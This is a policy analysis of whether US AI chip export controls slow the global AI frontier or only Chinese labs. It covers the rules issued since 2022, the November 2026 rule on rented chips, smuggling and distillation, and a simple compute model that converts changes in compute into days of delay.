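# Do Chip Export Controls Slow AI Progress Worldwide or Only in China?

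## What the controls restrict, and how they could change the pace of the frontier

Chip export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain semiconductors abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that Chinese companies would otherwise buy to develop artificial intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls are meant to sustain the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities.

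The controls also split the world's computing power for AI into two pools. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. The United States and its partners form the leading bloc, and China is the lagging bloc. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, a lag called the capability gap in this report.

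The frontier is the capability of the best AI models anywhere at a given time, and the pace of the frontier is how fast that capability rises. A policy that slows Chinese labs does not necessarily slow the frontier, because Chinese labs do not have the best models. The policy could speed up the frontier if the chips that China cannot buy go to the leading labs, or slow it if those labs would have learned a good deal from Chinese research that the policy prevented.

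### Chips, compute and training

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and producing or using one mostly involves multiplying tables of numbers together. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for drawing images, suit that work because they perform many multiplications at once. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, has designed its data-centre GPUs for this work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes special circuits that Nvidia added in 2017. The first version multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Each chip also needs fast memory close by, or it sits idle waiting for data. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked type that is among their scarcest components.

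Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. If arithmetic speed keeps improving at that rate, a buyer who has to stay with one generation of chip falls further behind the newest chips, by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, and it depends on the number and quality of the chips. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation, because data centres take three to six months to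 install the chips they buy.

Training a model means repeatedly showing it data and adjusting its numbers to improve its output, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes little computation per answer, but the answers go to a very large number of users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced the models on sale.

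### Why compute matters to progress

More compute allows a developer to train a larger model on more data. As the compute used to train language models has grown by many orders of magnitude, their prediction errors have fallen along a smooth curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. This is why the controls target chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, for the view that the "real cause" of the 2022 controls was a conclusion in the White House's National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

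Developers have acted on the same belief. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used for the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, which let a lab get more out of every chip it owns. Researchers usually have to test a new training method at several model sizes, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The supply of chips limits how many methods a lab can test each month and how realistic the tests are. A lab's progress therefore depends on its total stock of chips, not only on the size of its largest training run.

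Inference has recently become an input to research too, because AI systems now do part of the research. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month.

If extra compute stopped producing better models, moving chips from one lab to another would leave the frontier where it was. A Brookings commentary used this logic in February 2026, arguing that scaling seemed to have hit a wall and that strict controls had therefore lost much of their justification. Its premise no longer holds, because the top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that technique.

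### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means that officials start from refusal and rarely grant a licence, while "case-by-case review" means that they weigh each sale against listed conditions. The rules have to reach well beyond the United States because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule lets the bureau require a licence for goods that a foreign factory produces with American technology, software or equipment.

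In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) placed export controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. The equipment rules took effect first, on 7 October, and the rest followed over the next two weeks. The chip rules use technical thresholds, so companies can design products that fall just below them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia responded to the controls on its A100 and H100 chips by making the A800 and H800, for which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. That link matters when thousands of chips train one model together. A year later the bureau changed the test to one based on a chip's total processing performance (roughly its operations per second, weighted by the length of the numbers it handles) and how densely the chip packs that performance.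 The new test brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has much less computing power but fast memory.

Since 2025 the policy has both tightened and loosened. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster sees a long-run trend towards tighter control that has advanced "in fits and starts". One of the loosening steps was President Trump's announcement on Nvidia's H200 chip, which the legal publisher JD Supra dates to 8 December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

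| Date | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | New thresholds for total performance and performance density | The A800 and H800 now need a licence; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| 2024 | China-wide controls on HBM | Chinese chipmakers lose legal access to a key part |
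| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing, with countries in three tiers | The bureau announces in May 2025 that it will not enforce the rule, and formally rescinds most of it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | The bureau approves H20 sales in August 2025, with 15% of proceeds for the US government |
| December 2025 | Announcement that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, for a 25% fee | A rule of 15 January 2026 moves such chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
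| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best controlled GPU outperformed the best uncontrolled one by a factor of 23.6 before the H200 decision, and that the new policy could shrink that factor to 3.54. At the doubling time of 1.43 years, these ratios correspond to about six and a half and two and a half years of progress in GPU design. The ratios probably overstate the difference in total compute, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this requires more money, electricity and networking.

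Permission to sell does not guarantee delivery either. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Beijing had already restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

The November 2026 rule covers remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to treat rented chips like shipped ones. A separate Commerce Department directive in June 2026 restricted finished models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how it required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models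 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones and withdrew the models from everybody. The directive did not change the distribution of chips.

### Which comparison answers the question

Most assessments of the controls focus on China. For example, in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) judges them by China's ability to make its own chips, the sophistication of its AI models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. These are sensible tests of whether the policy met its aims, but they don't measure whether the world's best models now improve faster or more slowly.

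The capability gap between American and Chinese labs does not measure the pace of the frontier either, because it depends on how fast both sides progress. If the gap grew from six months to nine, Chinese labs might have slowed while American labs carried on as before, or American labs might have accelerated with chips that would otherwise have gone to China. Both could also have slowed, with China slowing more.

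The effect of the controls is the difference between the world as it is and the same world without them. Without the controls, Chinese companies would buy more Nvidia chips. They would still compete with American labs and publish only some of their methods, and their government would still want a domestic chip industry. American and Chinese labs never pooled their chips in a common project before 2022, so the lack of such a project is not an effect of the controls.

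### A simple model

The following simplified model was made for this comparison and does not come from a published source. It is meant to show which quantities determine the answer.

Let *L* be the compute of the leading bloc and *F* that of the lagging bloc. The research input that moves the frontier is

*R* = *L* + *s* × *F*

where *s*, the spillover share, is how much a unit of Chinese compute adds to US research relative to a unit of US compute. If American labs learn nothing from Chinese ones, *s* is 0. If Chinese labs published everything at once, and their results were as useful to American labs as the Americans' own, *s* would be 1. Reality presumably lies between these values, since several Chinese labs release their models and describe their methods, though with a delay and with omissions.

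The pace of the frontier is then proportional to *R* raised to a power λ:

pace ∝ *R*^λ

The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to research input. Doubling the input doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The value is probably below 1 because labs duplicate each other's experiments, they try the most promising ideas first, and some experiments can't start until others have produced results, however many chips are free.

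Now let the controls block *B* units of compute, counting only chips that Chinese companies would in fact have bought. Smuggled chips do not belong in *B*, because China has them, and neither do chips that Beijing would have turned away in any case. Two further quantities describe what happens next:

- The replacement share *d* is the fraction of the blocked compute that China replaces with its own chips. The lagging bloc's net loss is therefore *B* × (1 − *d*).
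- The reallocation share *r* is the compute the leading bloc gains for each unit that the controls keep from China. If factories are running at full capacity and American customers are waiting, a chip that cannot go to Shanghai goes to Texas, and *r* is close to 1. If the factory simply makes one chip fewer, *r* is 0.

The leading bloc gains *r* × *B*. The loss to the lagging bloc counts only at the rate *s*. Adding the two gives the change in research input:

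change in *R* = *B* × [*r* − *s*(1 − *d*)]

The controls speed up the frontier if *r* is larger than *s*(1 − *d*), and slow it down if it is smaller. The amount of compute blocked and the exponent λ affect the size of the change but not its direction. A larger replacement share makes acceleration more likely, because the frontier loses less Chinese research while the leading bloc keeps any chips it gained.

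An example with invented numbers shows the range. The leading bloc has 70 units of compute and the lagging bloc has 30. The controls block 20 units, China replaces none of them (*d* = 0), and λ is 0.5.

| *r* | *s* | *R* without controls | *R* with controls | Pace of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 | No change |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 80 | 11% slower |
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 90 | 13% faster |
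| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | No change |

The table contains "no change" twice, for different reasons. With both shares at 0, Chinese labs lose two thirds of their compute, but the frontier advances at the same pace because their work never contributed to it. With both at 1, the frontier loses a great deal of useful Chinese research, but American labs make up for all of it with the same chips.

Moderate values tend to cancel out. If *r* = 0.2, *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.15, or 0.05. Research input then rises from 79 to 80, and the frontier moves about 0.6% faster. If *r* is 0.1 instead, the frontier moves about 0.6% slower. So someone could know all three shares fairly well and still not know whether the frontier speeds up or slows down, although the effect would then be small.

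The US government has had to take a position on whether *r* is near 0 or near 1. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will neither delay American orders nor divert factory capacity from American customers. This condition would be pointless if the regulator thought that chips for China never reduced the supply to other buyers.

### From compute to time

A percentage of compute means little to most readers, and a number of days is easier to compare with the capability gap. Suppose that compute grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it has grown by *g*^*t*. To find out how long ordinary growth takes to supply an extra fraction *x*, set *g*^*t* equal to 1 + *x* and solve for *t*:

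years = ln(1 + *x*) / ln(*g*)

If compute triples every year, a bloc that gains 5% more compute reaches any given level about 16 days sooner (ln 1.05 / ln 3 ≈ 0.044 years).

The answer depends on which growth factor is used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its edition of 5 November 2026, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown that are not yet statistically significant. The total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year because the company has taken a rising share of the world's supply. The compute used in training runs has grown fivefold a year, partly for the same reason and partly because developers run them for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for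 leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

The conversions from here on use 2.5 because the controls act on chip sales. This choice guards against understating the effect, since each percentage point converts to more days when growth is slower.

| Change in compute | At 2.5× a year | At 3× a year | At 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 89 days later | 74 days later | 51 days later |
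| 1% more | 4 days sooner | 3 days sooner | 2 days sooner |
| 5% more | 19 days sooner | 16 days sooner | 11 days sooner |
| 20% more | 73 days sooner | 61 days sooner | 41 days sooner |
| 50% more | 162 days sooner | 135 days sooner | 92 days sooner |

Applying the formula to the model means setting *x* to the fractional change in *R*. In the invented example, the case with *r* = 0 and *s* = 1 reduces *R* by 20%, which delays the frontier by about 89 days. The case with *r* = 1 and *s* = 0 raises *R* by 29%, which brings the frontier forward by about 100 days. The moderate case, where research input rose from 79 to 80, brings it forward by 5 days. The conversion doesn't use the exponent λ because it depends only on when research input reaches a given level.

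A one-time change in the amount of compute shifts progress by a fixed amount of time. If a bloc always has 5% less compute than it would have had, it reaches each level of compute 19 days late, and that delay doesn't grow. A lower growth rate causes a delay that grows every year. If a policy reduced yearly growth from 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold, the frontier would lose about 16 days each year the policy lasted. An effect on growth that is small in any single year can therefore outweigh a large effect on the distribution of existing chips.

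Compute has grown exponentially while Epoch AI's capability index has risen linearly, which suggests that each further point on the index takes more compute than the last. The power law for pace (the formula with λ) therefore compares two worlds at the same date, when both face equally hard problems, and does not predict how the pace will change from year to year.

At 14 index points a year, 19 days of progress is about 0.7 points. For comparison, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in September 2026, a gap of about seven weeks on the same trend.

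### Where compute misleads

Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and some of its flaws bear directly on the effect of the controls. Epoch AI explains that the H100-equivalent, a unit of compute, converts between chips by their highest advertised speed at 8-bit arithmetic. This leaves out memory and the links between chips, the features that distinguished Nvidia's Chinese versions from the originals. The H20 looks weak by this measure, but it is much better at running models than at training them. Growth in raw compute can also differ widely from growth in the capacity to run models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

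Most AI compute is not used for frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped American developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and videos, or to run smaller models for businesses. A chip that the controls redirect from a Chinese lab to an American cloud company might be used for a leading lab's experiments or for film recommendations. The reallocation share counts both as a gain to the leading bloc, but only the experiments matter much for the pace of the frontier. Similarly, a chip blocked from China might never have been used for research.

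Finally, labs with equal compute do not produce equally good AI systems, because their researchers, data and accumulated know-how differ, and a better algorithm can substitute for many chips. The model accounts for this only through *s*, which it holds constant. But if scarcity drives Chinese researchers to find methods that save compute, and they publish them, each remaining unit of Chinese compute becomes more valuable to everyone, so the controls themselves raise *s*.

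### What the model omits

The model takes the growth of the leading bloc's compute, *g*, as given. But chip vendors fund the design of new products from sales of current ones. If the controls deprive Nvidia of Chinese revenue, and Nvidia spends less on research as a result, later chips will be worse or arrive later for every customer, including American labs. This would lower *g*, and the effect would accumulate.

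This account also leaves out effort. Companies and governments respond to a rival close behind them by raising budgets, approving power stations faster and shortening safety tests, so the pace may depend on the capability gap as well as on *R*. With a wide gap, the leading labs might relax, or they might equally decide that they can win and work harder.

The model also assumes that the leading bloc stays ahead with or without controls and uses all its compute as fast as it can. A government or a group of labs could choose to go slower. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier models so that safety work can keep up, is easier to consider when a rival is a year behind than when it is a month behind. To the extent that the controls provide such a lead and the leading labs choose to use it for pacing, the frontier could slow down even while *R* goes up.

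## The November 2026 rule on rented chips: how far the controls slow Chinese labs

Export controls most directly affect the Chinese labs that cannot buy the chips they want. The size of this effect has been hard to judge because Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad, and smugglers brought others into China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against the rentals. At least one leading Chinese lab had relied on them to develop its best model, so this rule should make it easier than earlier ones did to judge how much losing compute slows Chinese development.

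### What the rule requires

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security released it. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication on 19 November. The bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, and may still change the details after considering them.

The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials decide case by case. The requirement also applies after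 the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure the bureau adopted in its 2023 rules. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The limit is far below the size of any serious training cluster. The rule adds up data centres that share their workload over a network, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company might still rent smaller lots in many unconnected places, which could work for inference but not for a training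 run, in which all the chips constantly exchange data. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for online shoppers.

Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any buyer in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence.

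The last provision concerns foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. US rules already treated an advanced logic chip as a controlled AI chip unless the foundry or packaging company could show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to show this when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is from a country where AI chip exports require a licence. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad, which would have been one way to replace the Nvidia chips they cannot buy.

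### What smuggling and renting had supplied

The rental market grew because Chinese labs could use chips without owning them. Quartz (2026) reports that since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere outside the United States, including their foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this in guidance in May 2026, but allowed genuine data-centre operators to continue. A Malaysian-owned data centre could buy the chips and let a Chinese lab use them over the internet. Morrison Foerster says some of the new rule's statements about whether these past arrangements were legal are contestable.

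KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026. A large company, Alibaba, also used Nvidia chips abroad, which a company called Speedmatrix ran for it in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in a photo caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

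Smuggling has brought restricted Nvidia chips into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted chips that have ended up there need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If the estimate counts power that way, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to about a million H100s, or about 5% of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true share could be higher.

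SemiAnalysis keeps much of its evidence private, but some of it comes from public trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. This gap does not prove smuggling, because Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures, and many such servers contain no restricted chips. Prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues consider plausible only if many of them contained AI chips. From the public data alone, they estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

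They also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

If the rule works, it will add the rented and smuggled chips to the blocked compute (*B*). The controls of 2022 to 2025 may have looked weak partly because *B* was much smaller than the regulations suggested.

### The first effects on Chinese companies

Tencent and Alibaba reported their quarterly results in the week the rule took effect, and *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) describes what their executives told analysts. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the restrictions set "everyone back in China". The chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no impact on the cloud business, because it mainly runs finished models and can do so with fairly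 few Chinese chips.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45% before returning to 50% or more by 2028. The company's AI and cloud revenue had grown by 53% over the past year. A year at the lower rates would leave revenue about 5% to 15% below what 53% growth would have produced. Wu thought it was too early to judge the effect on Alibaba's Qwen models. He said the company's own chips could already support very large training runs, but he expected their production to increase only in 2027 or 2028.

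Executives have good reason to reassure investors, so Lau's admission that training will take longer is more credible than the optimistic statements around it. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua also raises some doubt about the claim that inference is safe, noting in the state-run Global Times that companies which had planned to run models on Nvidia's H200 now have to change their plans (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments was separate from the new rule.

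Smaller labs may be hit harder. A Reuters report in The Business Times, based on unnamed sources, covers two of them. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more between releases if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

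*路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, by the Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026), adds that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot has since rented more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. The article's sources estimate that its next model, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027, and that compute inside China cannot fill the gap.

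Suppliers reacted before the 90 days were up. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, while others looked for American tenants, and banks put loans for such projects on hold. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times. That would fit a sudden drop in Chinese demand, but prices can move for many reasons over a single month.

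### How much compute strict enforcement could remove

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study from December 2026, estimates the longer-run effect. Its measure is the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is. Rhodium Group, a research firm, compares two policies:

- Under strict enforcement, the United States closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China.
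- Under a transactional policy, Washington treats compute as something to bargain with. Chinese companies may rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. Smuggling and unregulated rentals still have to stop, or the policy has nothing to sell.

Each policy has a version in which China struggles to increase its own chip production and a version in which it succeeds.

| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030, weak Chinese production | Ratio in 2030, strong Chinese production |
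|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Strict enforcement doubles the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030, Chinese production matters more than the choice of policy, at least under strict enforcement, where the ratio ranges from 5 to 17 depending on production. The ratio that year is the same under strict enforcement with strong Chinese production as under the transactional policy with weak production. So if tighter controls caused Chinese factories to succeed, as Lau and some American critics of the controls expect, most of the policy's effect on the ratio would disappear within three years.

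Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, because the White House has changed direction before and fears Chinese retaliation. The strict scenario is therefore better read as a high estimate of the November rule's effect than as a forecast. It also assumes that smuggling ends and H200 licences are withdrawn, neither of which the rule achieves by itself.

### Why a sixfold lead in compute is worth only months

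The capability gap has been much smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap then seems to have shrunk. In July, Chow described major Chinese advances that increased the pressure on American companies (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). In late November, AFP still described Chinese labs as creeping closer to their rivals, but expected the new restrictions to slow them (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

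Forecasts of a wider gap appeared in the same week. The nine-month figure comes from the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a news analysis on the website Tom's Hardware, which describes Chinese models as falling behind "by up to nine months". It is unclear whether this means the whole gap or an addition to the existing one. If nine months is the whole gap, it is only two months above Epoch AI's average and well within the range since 2023. Two days after the Tom's Hardware article, according to Tao, the broadcaster CNBC reported that the gap could widen through 2027.

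The delays Reuters reported are a different quantity because they concern release dates. Suppose each new Moonshot model trails the frontier by the same amount at release. The gap then grows until the next release, so doubling the interval from six months to 12 adds three months to the average gap. The national gap would grow by less because other Chinese labs release models in between.

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year in both blocs, a bloc with one sixth of its rival's compute needs ln 6 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.96 years, or about 23 months, to reach the amount its rival has today. The observed lag is less than a third of what this difference in compute alone would imply.

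One reason is that a given result gets cheaper. When researchers find better algorithms, a lab can match last year's best model with less compute than the original developer used. Let *k* be the ratio of compute between the blocs and *a* the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. The lagging bloc catches up with a fixed target after *t* years, when its growing compute meets the falling requirement:

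(*g* × *a*)^*t* = *k*, so *t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g* × *a*)

With *k* = 6, *g* = 2.5 and an illustrative *a* of 3, the lag is 0.89 years, or about 11 months. This assumes that Chinese labs get better algorithms without delay, from published papers, from staff who change jobs, or by discovering them independently. Under this assumption, the predicted lag is much closer to the real one, even without counting distillation or smuggling.

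National totals also exaggerate the compute gap between leading labs, since so much of the compute isn't used for frontier work, and a Chinese lab that concentrates on research can narrow the gap further. Once a rival has shown that a method works, followers can also skip many of the experiments that failed, an advantage that chip counts don't measure.

Leaky enforcement also matters, but less than the public debate suggests. Rhodium Group already counts rented and smuggled chips as compute available to Chinese companies. The leaks help explain why the compute ratio is 6 rather than 12, but not why a ratio of 6 produces a gap of only seven months.

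The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of strict enforcement. Doubling the ratio adds ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years, or about nine months, if only compute matters. If better algorithms spread freely, it adds only about four months. The higher number agrees with the forecast from Tom's Hardware, probably by coincidence. Four to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the delay for Chinese labs under full enforcement. Weak enforcement or a quick increase in Chinese chip production would shorten the delay.

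### Distillation

Distillation gives Chinese labs another way to narrow the gap, and American companies have restricted it in the same months that the government restricted chips. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them, so the student learns from existing solutions instead of having to find them.

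AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents on using US models to train Chinese ones. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice appeals to labs with little compute because one expensive query can be used again and again.

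The scale of distillation has grown since. According to 陳, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that seemed to come from distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. In July, Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credited original improvements to the model's architecture.

People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for the shrinking gap between US and Chinese models and urged tighter export controls. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor,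 alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since American companies want protection from cheap competitors and Chinese companies want credit for their own work.

Distillation has limits that make the strongest version of the American claim hard to believe. It transfers only selected skills, and the student still needs a good base model, which takes a great deal of compute to train. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Still, losing it does seem to hurt Chinese labs. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay of GLM-5.5 partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, the lab reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns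 to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Safeguards at two companies therefore make distillation harder but don't end it.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips and distillation, but also espionage, returning researchers, the use of American models as research assistants, and purchased training environments (sets of practice tasks that score a model's attempts automatically). They single out distillation because its influence may be large and companies can do something about it.

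This division also matters for the pace of the frontier. A model trained on Claude's answers may be excellent value for its users, but Anthropic learns little from it. If much of Chinese progress consists of such copying, the spillover share *s* is low, and slowing that progress does little to slow the frontier. American researchers gain more from the original work that Chinese labs publish.

### What the first weeks can show

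The evidence so far supports a slowdown in China, but little of it shows how much the November rule has contributed. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, but the rule only took effect on 19 November. A large model needs months of training and testing, so the rule can hardly have caused the original delay. It may have caused the further delay into 2027, but that is still a prediction. Moonshot's longer interval also depends on the company losing all of its overseas compute, and existing data centres can serve Chinese customers until February while they apply for licences.

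At almost the same time, American labs tightened their defences against distillation, Nvidia stopped shipping H200-class chips, and the rule restricted chip rentals. These changes also interact, because a lab with less compute has more reason to distil, but if it can't, it needs more compute to learn the same skills by trial and error. Adding up separate estimates of the effects of less compute and less distillation could therefore understate their combined effect.

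Better evidence should come from comparing companies. If Moonshot, which trained mostly on rented chips, falls behind labs that own their hardware, that would suggest the rule is the cause. If all the labs that used American models as teachers slow down by a similar amount, whatever their hardware, the distillation safeguards would be the likelier cause. Model size could also help, because a shortage of compute should lead to smaller models and fewer large training runs. Z.ai has in the meantime released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) instead of the roughly 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. The release fits either explanation, because a company whose flagship is late for any reason will want another product to sell while it waits.

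### What slower Chinese labs mean for the frontier

Even a large delay in China translates into a small one at the frontier. Under Rhodium Group's ratio of 6, the leading bloc has 6 units of compute (*L*) for each unit in the lagging bloc (*F*). Strict enforcement doubles the ratio, which would reduce *F* from 1 to 0.5 if the whole change came from China's side. This leaves out, for now, any chips that American companies gain.

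If the spillover share (*s*) is 0.3, total research input falls by 2.4%, from 6.3 to 6.15, which delays the frontier by about 10 days. The delay is about three days if *s* is 0.1 and about 30 days in the extreme case where *s* is 1. The same loss of compute delays Chinese labs by four to nine months.

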